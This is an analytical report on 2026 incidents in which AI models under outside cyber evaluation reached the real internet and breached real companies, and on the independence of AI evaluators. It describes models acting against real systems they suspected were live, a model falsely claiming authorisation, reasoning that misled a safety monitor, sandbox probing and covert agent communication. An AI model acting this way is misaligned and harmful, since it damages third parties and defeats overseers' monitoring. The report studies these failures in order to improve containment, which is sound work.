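Anthropic admitted that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It still says the incidents would not have happened in a properly isolated environment, and it found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task or tried to hide their actions. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described several other kinds of misbehaviour, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and ranked them all as significantly less severe than these incidents.

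### What happened when Anthropic replayed the runs

Anthropic changed its view mainly because of experiments on the transcripts. In the most important ones, which it calls resampling, researchers restart a model many times from a chosen point in a recorded run, usually after editing what the model has just seen, and count how often it takes the same harmful action. This can show which evidence would have changed the outcome, but the restarted model's context still includes its earlier bad decisions, and it may simply keep acting on them.

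Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model the output of each action in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of these outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only about 1% of them as real. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

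Some of that gap may have been reasonable, because the copies saw each output without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's statement that the exercise was a simulation. A person who had been told it was a simulation would also be slower to conclude that a website was real.

In a resampling test, researchers replayed the model from the moment when it was about to commit to publishing its package, and added signs that the registry was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays with these signs, up from about 11% without them. But it went on to act against real systems in about 45% of replays in both cases. In one replay, the model wrote that the registry looked real, or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

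The model stopped publishing the package by its original route only when researchers added a line saying that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead.

The model's own preceding turns also affected whether it stopped. Researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied how long before the harmful action the model saw it. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before the action, and in 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

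The model's answers to questions asked partway through the run followed a similar pattern. Just after it had committed to publishing the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect the real world. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. The model also admitted possible harm more often when it thought nobody would read its answer, doing so in 27% of answers described as private notes and 13% of the others.

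Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal activity, and found weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down. It considers these results inconclusive. The model's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when it could not.

The internal research model stopped on its own, which Anthropic had in July called the behaviour it most wanted to see. Researchers restarted it from that point and let it run for up to 10 more actions. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays, so stopping when it did may have been luck. When the researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, it backed off every time.

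This is also a reason to be cautious about Google's case. The evidence that Gemini acted appropriately is that it stopped on three occasions, which doesn't show how often it would have continued.

Another experiment supports a more sympathetic reading of the research model. Researchers gave it a command for ending a task that had become impossible and promised not to penalise it for using it. In every replay, the model gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had also tried to quit. A working way to quit might have prevented both incidents, even with the internet connection still open.

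**Opus 4.7.** This model knew that it was attacking a real company and appeared to believe that it had permission. Anthropic tested the two beliefs separately:

| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model engaged the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence that the company was real and had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23%, almost all of it only reading |
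| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

When asked, the model said in 75% of answers that it had authorisation. When researchers then asked who had granted it, the model admitted every time that it had none. Of the three models, Opus 4.7 most supports the view that the setup was to blame, because a clear statement of scope would probably have stopped it. But it raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

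### The replication

Seven runs are too few to compare models, so Anthropic built a simulated version of the problem. It gave the models capture-the-flag tasks on a realistic but fake internet, and the only solution to each task lay outside the stated scope. An automated auditor created the situation and tried to draw out bad behaviour. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

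Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate, at 12%. Opus 4.7 had a rate of 22%, although it had attacked a real company in four runs at Irregular.

These percentages don't predict how often a model would do harm in ordinary use, because the auditor was provoking the models and the tasks were impossible by design. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had correctly concluded that the environment was fake. Attacking a simulated company harms nobody, but a model may also attack a real company that it mistakes for a simulation. The comparison between models is more informative than the absolute rates, since all of them faced the same kind of task.

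A second simulation suggests that the behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could complete only by probing or breaking the boundary of their test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. In a simplified re-creation of the Hugging Face attack, none of Anthropic's released models attacked the simulated platform. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat on tasks attacked it in 38% of runs.

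The differences between models are the best evidence against Irregular's view. The open connection and the vague prompt explain why the models could reach real companies, but not why models in the same position behaved differently.

Anthropic has also found that Mythos 5 may have done so badly because its training left out exercises that rewarded accepting failure when a task was impossible. Anthropic had also trained a version with these exercises, but staff found the one without them much more usable. That version scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, and Anthropic released it as Mythos 5. In a later experiment, a version that received more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, has agreed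 to examine all four incidents.

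## Who found the breaches, who disclosed them and what the labs changed

Anthropic, one of Irregular's clients, found the breaches in Irregular's test environment in July 2026, about six months after the first one. Irregular had not discovered them itself. Anthropic looked only because OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's machine |
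| April | The earliest of Anthropic's other three incidents |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| Early July | Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 breaks into another company |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its transcripts, stops its cyber evaluations and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and starts contacting the victims |
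| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about a case involving OpenAI's models |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its case |
| 5 August | The Information reports Meta's case, and Meta confirms it |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes its own account |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes conditions for outside testers |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January breach and an agreement with METR |
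| 18 September | Google confirms its case after a report in The Wall Street Journal |
| 3 November | Lahav discusses the error with Bloomberg |
| Early December | METR's findings have still not appeared |

Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed their cases about six days after learning of them. Meta and Google commented publicly only after the press had the story. Calcalist reports that Meta first learned of its case from Irregular. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that the model had changed a website's database and that Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity.

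Google waited the longest to disclose, keeping quiet for about seven weeks after it learned of the hacks. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google found out at the end of July and felt that it did not have to make the hacks public. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026) says Google kept quiet for months, but Google apparently didn't know about the hacks for the first two of those months.

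The delay in discovering the breaches probably did more harm than the delay in disclosing them. Irregular says that models from several clients attacked the same real website. If anyone had noticed the January breach and sealed the environment, the later attacks could not have happened.

### Why Irregular did not notice

Irregular gives several reasons why the breaches were hard to spot. They were rare and came late in runs hundreds of turns long, and the logs were full of attacks that the models were supposed to make. Ordinary monitoring software raises an alarm when someone guesses passwords or copies a database, and in a hacking test it would do so constantly. There would also be too many actions to check easily. For example, 5,000 runs of 500 turns each would produce 2.5 million.

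Time was also short, as Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. The Claude runs that went wrong involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so the longest would have left at most 14 to 38 hours for review. Lahav also cited time pressure in November. But a deadline doesn't explain why nobody found the January breach in the months after it had passed.

Checking whether traffic has left a sealed network is much easier than telling a permitted attack from a forbidden one, because any connection to a public address is a fault. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that remained. Irregular allowed internet access in some tests, which would have made this check harder, but it could have compared connections with a list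 of approved addresses.

AISI's incident in the same weeks suggests that such monitoring can work. According to OpenAI, AISI began its evaluation on 25 July, and its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July. AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. The models it was testing were also carrying out authorised attacks, so its logs must have had a similar problem.

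In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called keeping models off the internet a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, whose company Gray Swan also tests models before release, said in the same article that a tester could follow every existing best practice and still probably need new ones. Mittelsteadt's point fits Irregular's case better, because the connection was already open, while Fredrikson's fits the Hugging Face attack, where models broke through the isolation.

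Another missed signal was in what the models wrote. Opus 4.7 wrote in all four of its runs that the system it was attacking was real, and Gemini stopped after recognising real companies. Searching the models' written reasoning for such remarks might have exposed both cases, but it would have helped less with Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic could have made that search itself, since it had the transcripts. It admitted in August that its automated reviews, run after the evaluations, had generally covered only a sample of transcripts, and that its monitoring had missed "third-party evaluations above all". Even its July search overlooked a batch of runs with internet access, which contained the January breach. Staff found that batch in August while collecting material for METR. SecurityWeek identifies Irregular as the partner in that case too.

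The companies have described the original error differently. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the labs and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards. In November, Lahav said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular corrected the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes's summary of Bloomberg's report. Before the fix, the environment had been open, at least at times, since January.

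### One evaluator, several rival clients

After Anthropic alerted Irregular, the company held confidential information about several competing clients. This let it check other clients' runs for the same fault, and it warned OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. If each lab had used its own test environment, the others would have learned much less about their own environments from Anthropic's discovery.

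But Irregular's duty to its clients also affected what it told the public. The summary of its August account says it timed the post "to follow public comments from all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented publicly. When Google confirmed its case in September, an Irregular spokesperson told Sabin that it involved the same security issues as the others and that the relevant labs had known since late July.

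So Irregular either did not count Google as a relevant customer or published a false statement. A reader of the summary would reasonably have concluded that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. Further down, the August post is more accurate, saying only that the timing allowed "some of the relevant parties" to complete their disclosures.

Mercer (2026) raised this question on 7 August in *Irregular Won't Reveal If More AI Labs Were Hit by Same Evaluation*. The later record supports the title's claim, because another lab was affected and Irregular, by its own account, already knew. The week the article appeared, Irregular told Calcalist that there were "no additional open issues". This may have been true of unrepaired faults, but it also sounded like an assurance that no more cases would emerge.

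Irregular may have been more open with its clients. OpenAI wrote on 4 August that Irregular had "communicated about related incidents involving other labs" from the same environment. Anthropic was then the only other lab that had publicly described such a case, but OpenAI used the plural "labs". OpenAI didn't say whether Irregular named them. If Irregular did, a competitor learned about Meta's or Google's breach before the public did.

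Irregular could have announced how many clients were affected without naming them. But there are so few labs that reporters might have worked out the names, so even giving a number could have conflicted with its confidentiality promises. Labs and evaluators could settle this by agreeing in advance how long an evaluator must wait before disclosing a fault in its own systems.

### Who should have told the victims

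The victims needed to know before the public did, because they had to replace stolen passwords and restore altered data. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three affected organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion, and was still trying to contact the third. Google says it made sure that the three companies in its case knew, and Irregular says it made sure that the affected parties in general knew.

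The labs do not name the victims in their accounts, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson declined to identify them. This protects companies with weak security from further attacks, but it also prevents outsiders from asking the victims when they heard about the breaches or whether the labs have described the damage correctly.

It is legally unclear who had to notify the victims. Mercer writes that it is unsettled whether the evaluator, the lab or both have the main legal obligation to the victims, and that no law requires a lab to search its old tests for breaches. Assembly Bill 316, a California law in force since January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The law applies to both the lab and the evaluator, but it doesn't divide responsibility between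 them.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points to another gap, because companies have to report only the incidents they know about. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, and OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model circumvents security controls, but a company that never looks through its logs would have nothing to report. Few developers could afford a search as large as Anthropic's, though most also have far fewer transcripts to check.

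Both the lab and the evaluator had good reason to contact the victims, since the lab's model did the damage and the evaluator's environment made it possible. The simplest rule would be that whoever finds a breach first must tell the victim immediately. Anthropic was the first to find the breaches in its first three cases, and Irregular was the first in OpenAI's and Meta's.

Senator Blunt Rochester asked Meta to provide a time-stamped account of the breach by 7 September, including when it contacted the victim, whether it had told any federal agency, and whether staff had watched the tests as they ran. The senator also called for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. The letter went to Meta, although Irregular was better placed to answer several of the questions about the test environment.

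### What Anthropic now asks of testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. When it published Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, it had resumed them under new conditions. It has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these practices:

- Run tests with no internet access by default, and verify this before every evaluation. The only outside connection should be to the service that runs the model.
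- Before the real tests, have the model try to escape the environment under close human supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.
- Check that each challenge has a solution, because a model that can't reach its target often looks for another way to finish.
- State in the prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. Phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet".
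- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, and end any run that goes out of scope.

The prompt's wording matters because an instruction not to use the internet, unlike the old prompts' false statement that Claude had no internet access, still applies when someone has left a connection open by mistake.

The check for a solution is less complete, because in two of Anthropic's incidents the model lost its target only partway through the run, and both challenges could have passed a check beforehand. The conditions also don't require testers to search for real companies with the same name as an invented one, or to warn other clients and victims when something goes wrong. OpenAI said in August that its review of outside testing would cover incident notification.

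Anthropic has built a monitor for its own tests that blocks a suspicious action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. It found that its new live monitors reliably catch the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents, and that the ordinary cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. Such filters were off for testing, so only the test environment was there to contain the models.

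Irregular disabled the affected evaluation. It also cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new containment process, a person familiar with the matter told Semafor. The company has promised more human review of what models do, a team to challenge the company's assumptions about security, and repeated checks of the fictional names in its tests, since someone can register a matching domain after a test is built.

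Scores from before and after these changes may not be comparable, because a model that can't look up documentation or download a tool may do worse than the same model with an internet connection. Anthropic's conditions allow tests that need the internet if the tester can reliably stop a model that goes outside its scope.

Irregular also promised a white paper on running cyber evaluations safely, to which OpenAI plans to contribute. On 3 November, EconoTimes reported that the white paper still had no publication date.

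### METR's investigation

METR's investigation could provide the first detailed outside account. Its agreement with Anthropic lets METR see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to Anthropic's staff, who may share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, so it would have ended by early November unless the two extended it, which Anthropic said it was willing to do.

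METR appears to have published nothing on the incidents by early December. On 20 October it published a separate and much lighter piece of work, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it made no redactions.

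The terms Anthropic has described cover access to its own transcripts and staff. They don't mention access to Irregular's logs or engineers, or to the other labs' cases. METR may therefore be able to explain what Claude did but not why Irregular missed it.

### Why the clients stayed

Nevo's statement that Irregular lost no clients appears accurate, as far as outsiders can check. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with the company while they investigated. Irregular's September assessment of GPT-6 Astra is stronger evidence, because it shows that OpenAI used the company for a major release after the breaches. Anthropic did not name its testers when it said it had resumed external tests.

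Nevo told Globes that relationships with clients had become stronger and that more people were applying for jobs. But in Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*, he said Irregular still had research to do with the labs on tools to prevent damage.

The clients had good reason to reconsider using Irregular. It had failed at isolation, a basic requirement for a company that runs hacking tests, and had not noticed for months. But it knows more about this failure than any replacement would, and it passed on the warning quickly once it had one. Anthropic also said it was planning its fixes as if the responsibility were its own, which makes it less likely to drop a supplier.

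The clients also had few alternatives. Globes, citing CNBC, lists METR and Apollo Research as the other organisations that can do advanced cyber testing of AI models. A lab that left could no longer compare a new model with earlier ones on Irregular's private challenges, and would have to give another company access to its unreleased models. The clients' decision to stay may therefore show only that switching was difficult.

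Most of the harm fell on organisations that had never hired Irregular and so had no contract to cancel. The models had entered their accounts and databases. Irregular says it has no evidence that any customer's systems were breached or any customer's data leaked.

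## What independence requires of an evaluator, and where the firm stands

The open internet connection was a failure of competence. Irregular didn't check its environment properly, and nobody has suggested that a client wanted the connection left open. Independence is about whether Irregular would report a result its client didn't want to hear.

Accountants have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI evaluators have, because companies choose and pay their own auditors. The code of ethics from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) divides independence into two parts. Independence in fact, which the code calls independence of mind, means reaching a conclusion free of influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would probably lead a reasonable and informed outsider to conclude that the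 auditor's judgement had suffered.

An evaluator can be independent without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. A firm that earns large fees from a lab may still report every result faithfully, and a volunteer may soften a report because a friend works at the lab. Outsiders can't observe an evaluator's state of mind, so they mostly have to go by appearance. This makes it much easier to say how independent Irregular looks than how independent it is.

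The code doesn't bind Irregular, which is not an accounting firm. But IESBA has applied the same approach outside accounting. Its standards for firms that check companies' sustainability reports cover both accountants and non-accountants, and IESBA (2025) describes them in a fact sheet as "profession-agnostic" and equivalent to the standards for audits.

### Competence, honesty and access

An independent evaluator can still be incompetent, dishonest or badly informed. Irregular's August claim that it had waited for "all relevant customers" to comment, when Google had not commented, raises a question about its honesty, or at least its care. But even an evaluator that wrote only true statements would lack independence if its client decided which of them to publish.

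Access is how much the lab lets the evaluator see. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined the attack on Hugging Face. Citing The New York Times, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) then wrote to OpenAI that it had dictated the terms of their audit and supplied data on only a single week. Other researchers later found that OpenAI's agents had been communicating through an abandoned German website for weeks. Under those conditions, even an auditor with no stake in the result could miss most of what happened.

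The labs have since promised outsiders more access. Sam Altman said OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee level" access, and in November the company began a pilot that places outside assessors in its offices. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the promise. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run the pilot.

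Irregular has unusually good access to AI models, since it tests them before release and with their safeguards off. This access makes its results more informative, but it is also something the company could lose.

### Money, loyalty and pressure

IESBA lists five kinds of threat that can compromise an auditor: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. A threat doesn't establish that the auditor is biased, but the auditor must ask whether a reasonable and informed outsider would accept the level of risk. If not, the auditor must remove the cause, add a safeguard or turn down the work.

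A self-interest threat is the risk that money or another interest will sway the auditor's judgement. Under the code, fees that a client negotiates and pays always create this threat. IESBA still accepts this client-pays model, in which the party being assessed chooses and pays the assessor, because people who use company accounts generally accept it.

The rules tighten when an audit firm depends heavily on one client's fees. They are strictest for public interest entities, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, whose accounts many people rely on. If such a client provides more than 15% of the firm's fees for two years running, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review its work before it issues an opinion. If this continues for five years, the firm must normally resign. For other clients the threshold is 30% for five years, and the firm does not have to resign.

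Irregular probably crosses the 15% line with at least one lab. Ynetnews reported in late 2025 that most of the company's revenue came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Even if the three together supplied just over half, the largest supplied at least a sixth, or about 17%. The largest lab's share is probably higher, because "most" usually means more than a bare majority and the three are unlikely to pay equal amounts.

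An audit firm can stay on after five years if there is a compelling public-interest reason, and IESBA's example is a lack of other firms able to do the job. Irregular could plausibly make that argument. But an audit firm that uses the exception needs an outside reviewer for every later opinion and the agreement of a regulator or professional body, and AI evaluators have no comparable body.

Investors who own shares in both Irregular and a lab add to the threat to Irregular's independence, though the bias does not always favour the lab being tested. A shareholder in OpenAI, for example, gains nothing from a flattering report on Anthropic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, for overlooking this. The forum's independence conditions, AEF-1, rule out control of the evaluator by the company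 under test but not by a competitor. American heart specialists apply a stricter rule when they write treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug cannot vote on the recommendations concerned.

Advocacy is the threat that an auditor promotes its client's position so far that it stops being objective. For Irregular, this threat looks real but modest. The firm has twice come close to advocacy. In several assessments it told readers that OpenAI's High rating was conservative, an argument OpenAI could have made for itself. In August it wrote that the main incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. But Anthropic later said publicly that its own models had been reckless, so Irregular was not repeating that client's position.

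Familiarity is the threat that a long or close relationship makes the auditor too sympathetic to the client. Irregular has many such relationships. Its founders recruited their first clients from people they already knew, did the work for free, and later published jointly with Anthropic. The company's press release describes it as working "side by side" with OpenAI and Anthropic. After the summer's breaches, Nevo told Globes that the company and its clients were discussing a deeper partnership.

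Nevo also used to work at Google, now a client. Many journals would expect him to disclose that. Bak-Coleman cites the rule at PNAS, an American scientific journal, that an author's competing interests count if they fall within 48 months before submission. By that standard, Nevo's old job would be relevant to Google's May 2026 tests unless he left before May 2022. AEF-1 covers only staff who work for the lab at the time of the evaluation. Nevo worked on wildfires at Google, so this is a weak tie, but a short disclosure would let readers judge it.

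Nonprofit evaluators have the same difficulty. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, according to Bak-Coleman. METR did disclose the talks, but the form still correctly recorded that nobody on the team was employed there at the time.

Intimidation is the threat that actual or perceived pressure will stop an auditor from acting objectively. A lab can create that pressure without threatening anyone, because it can choose another evaluator next time. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with this, since the hope of future access can shape the current evaluation. This applies strongly to Irregular, whose growth plans depend on seeing models early. But the company has some protection, because the labs have few alternatives for advanced cyber tests.

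An evaluator also depends on lab employees who are willing to talk to it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). One of them, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says the company told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI denies that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link them to METR. Whatever the reason, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell outside evaluators, including Irregular.

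### What OpenAI's contract terms allow

In November 2025 OpenAI published what it calls illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside assessors. They seem to come from more than one contract, because the assessor is a "Supplier" in some passages and a "Researcher" in another. Irregular's contract may therefore differ. But OpenAI lists Irregular's GPT-5 assessment among the work it reviewed before publication, so at least the approval requirement seems to have applied.

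The contract excerpts protect information such as OpenAI's technology, finances and customers. They also class as confidential the terms of the contract and the "Supplier Work Product", meaning what the evaluator itself produces. The evaluator may use this information only to perform its services for OpenAI. Under these terms, Irregular would have to treat its own test scores much like OpenAI's secrets, and it could not tell readers what it had agreed to.

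Exceptions cover information that is already public, that the evaluator already had, or that it got legitimately from someone else. In one excerpt, the duty also ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

Confidentiality probably affected what Irregular said in the summer too. Irregular already knew about Google's case when a reporter asked on 7 August whether any other clients were affected, but a spokesperson could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Constantin (2026) notes in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that each lab disclosed separately, so the clients decided when the public would find out.

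The evaluator keeps, or gets back from OpenAI, a right to use its work for research and education, but it must submit anything it wants to publish to OpenAI for written approval. OpenAI's stated aim is to check confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its grounds for refusing or set a deadline for its answer.

METR worked under a similar arrangement when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) notes at the top of its report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams required review and approval of the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. The communications team's involvement is telling, since checking for trade secrets or technical errors isn't normally its job. METR also reports that its main measurement depended heavily on how it was done, so OpenAI did not insist on a tidy result.

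In September 2026 OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors. One gives the company time to fix findings before they are published (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That is easy to justify in security work, where publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. A delay also restricts assessors much less than a right to refuse publication, provided the delay has an end.

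OpenAI lets evaluators publish their work only for purposes that "are not commercial in nature". This clause would rarely affect a nonprofit, but it is awkward for Irregular, whose published assessments also advertise the company. OpenAI approved the GPT-5 assessment anyway, so it apparently doesn't read the clause so strictly as to forbid this.

The clause could matter more for the company's plans. Lahav wants to use early access to spot new kinds of attack and build defences for other customers. Under the published terms, Irregular could not use what it learned from an unreleased OpenAI model in a product for a bank. It may have negotiated an exception or may rely on general experience that no contract covers.

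OpenAI says that "no payment is ever contingent on the results" of an assessment. This promise appears in the post itself but not in the contract excerpts, though the contracts may well contain it. It matches a firm rule in accounting: IESBA's code bars audit firms from charging a fee that depends on the outcome of an audit. The promise covers the fee for the current work but not whether OpenAI will hire the same evaluator for the next model, which such a promise could not easily cover.

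### A finding the client dislikes

Suppose that Irregular tests an unreleased OpenAI model with its safeguards off, and the model breaks through a hardened browser in 12 of 30 runs. OpenAI's draft system card states that the model cannot attack hardened targets. This case is invented, and it assumes that the published excerpts apply to Irregular in full. What Irregular could publish would change over time:

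1. **Before release.** Irregular could publish nothing without OpenAI's written approval. The result is confidential as the output of an unreleased model and again as Irregular's own work product. Irregular could not explain its silence by quoting the contract, because the terms are confidential too.
2. **After release.** The model on sale is now public, but the version Irregular tested is not. The excerpts count "versions and snapshots" separately, so results from a configuration with the safeguards off would probably stay confidential.
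3. **With a new test.** Irregular could buy ordinary access and test the public version at its own expense, as it did with the Chinese model GLM-5.2. The excerpts exempt results from generally available technology. But the public version has filters against hacking, so the test might produce 0 successes in 30 runs and seem to support OpenAI.
4. **After two years.** The duty of confidentiality would end unless the result counted as a trade secret. By then few people would still be using the model.

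A court order or a law could require Irregular to disclose the result earlier. Irregular would then have to try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The excerpts contain no exception that lets an evaluator warn a government or the public on its own initiative.

Irregular could tell OpenAI at any point that it disagrees, and that may be enough. OpenAI might repeat the test, correct the system card and raise the model's rating. The public would then get accurate information without learning that the two had disagreed. OpenAI's own verdict on Astra was harsher than Irregular's, which suggests that it does not always resist bad news about hacking.

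If OpenAI rejected a finding, readers would see either an approved assessment without it or no assessment at all. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had rejected a finding or Irregular had found nothing. The approval clause therefore weakens the appearance of independence even if OpenAI has never used it to suppress a result.

A statement like METR's would help a little, by telling readers that the lab approved the text. METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR, but they know it has at least considered whether the redactions matter.

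### Anthropic's and Google's terms

Much less is public about Irregular's agreements with its other clients. OpenAI's excerpts show only what OpenAI asks of its evaluators, and Anthropic's and Google's terms may differ.

Most of the evidence about Anthropic comes from its dealings with parties other than Irregular. Its August conditions for outside testers don't cover publication or pay, but it kept a veto over METR's October review of its Risk Report. Anthropic bars teams that depend entirely on the labs from reviewing those reports. That rule might not exclude Irregular, which also earns money from governments, but Irregular is still close to the kind of firm the rule was written to exclude.

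Google has published even less. Its researchers thanked Irregular in 2025 for access to Irregular's platform, and Nevo and Globes both name Google as a client. Neither fact shows who may publish results, who owns them, or what Google pays. But Google took part in METR's review on terms that let METR make its statement about redactions, so Google has accepted some outside publication.

Evaluators can be more open than this. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states in advance what the nonprofit will assess during six weeks in OpenAI's offices, what it expects to publish and the conditions its staff will work under. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire and METR as the other participants, and its protocols cover conflict disclosures, cooling-off periods and disputes. Irregular is not part of the pilot. It could publish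 a similar notice before each of its evaluations without revealing test answers, though under OpenAI's published terms it would need the lab's consent.

### When the evaluator judges its own work

Self-review is the threat that an auditor will not properly evaluate work that it or someone else in its firm has done. It can arise without greed or pressure, because people tend to miss their own mistakes and make the same assumptions when they look again.

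Before providing another service to a client, an auditor must ask under IESBA's rules whether the results could affect the accounts it will audit, and whether the audit team would then evaluate or rely on its own firm's work. If both are possible and the client is a public interest entity, the firm may not provide the service, because IESBA holds that no safeguard can make the threat to independence acceptable for such clients. The firm may still advise on matters that come up during the audit, as long as the client makes the decisions.

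Irregular builds the tests, runs the environment, advises labs on security and, according to Nevo, helps train their models. The table compares these activities with the closest equivalents in an audit, treating a lab as a public interest entity.

| Irregular's activity | Closest equivalent in an audit | Likely result under the code |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and running hacking challenges | Planning and carrying out the audit | Allowed |
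| Recommending fixes after a test | Advice on problems found during the audit | Allowed if the client decides |
| Designing a lab's defences and then testing them | Designing the accounting system | Banned |
| Helping to train a model and then testing it | Helping to prepare the accounts | Banned |

Evaluators normally build their own tests, but this leaves some questions that Irregular is badly placed to answer. Its FrontierCyber difficulty labels did not predict very well which challenges the models would solve, and only Irregular can see the challenges and correct the labels. The same problem would arise if Irregular reviewed a lab's internal tests. Sequoia Capital confirms that Anthropic and the UK government both use SOLVE, Irregular's own scale, so Irregular would partly be reviewing its own work if it reviewed their tests.

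The summer's breaches were a much clearer case. Irregular investigated a failure in its own environment and traced it to a single scenario, while Anthropic counted four challenges. Irregular may have meant something narrower, but an outside investigator would have had less reason to prefer the smaller number. Irregular had to investigate because it held the logs, but it could also have given them to someone else.

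The security advice threatens Irregular's independence only in some circumstances. Capture-the-flag tests measure how well a model attacks other systems, and a security roadmap for the lab's offices has no effect on that. But Irregular says that its platform also tests how well models resist attackers, and that it is designing and building "the field's most critical defenses". If it tested a model protected by its own defences, it would be checking its own design.

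Training raises the hardest questions. Nevo did not tell Globes which models the company had helped to train or what the work involved. The effect on Irregular's tests would depend on the kind of help:

- If Irregular helps a model learn to refuse harmful requests, its hacking scores would change little, because testers try to remove refusals before they measure ability.
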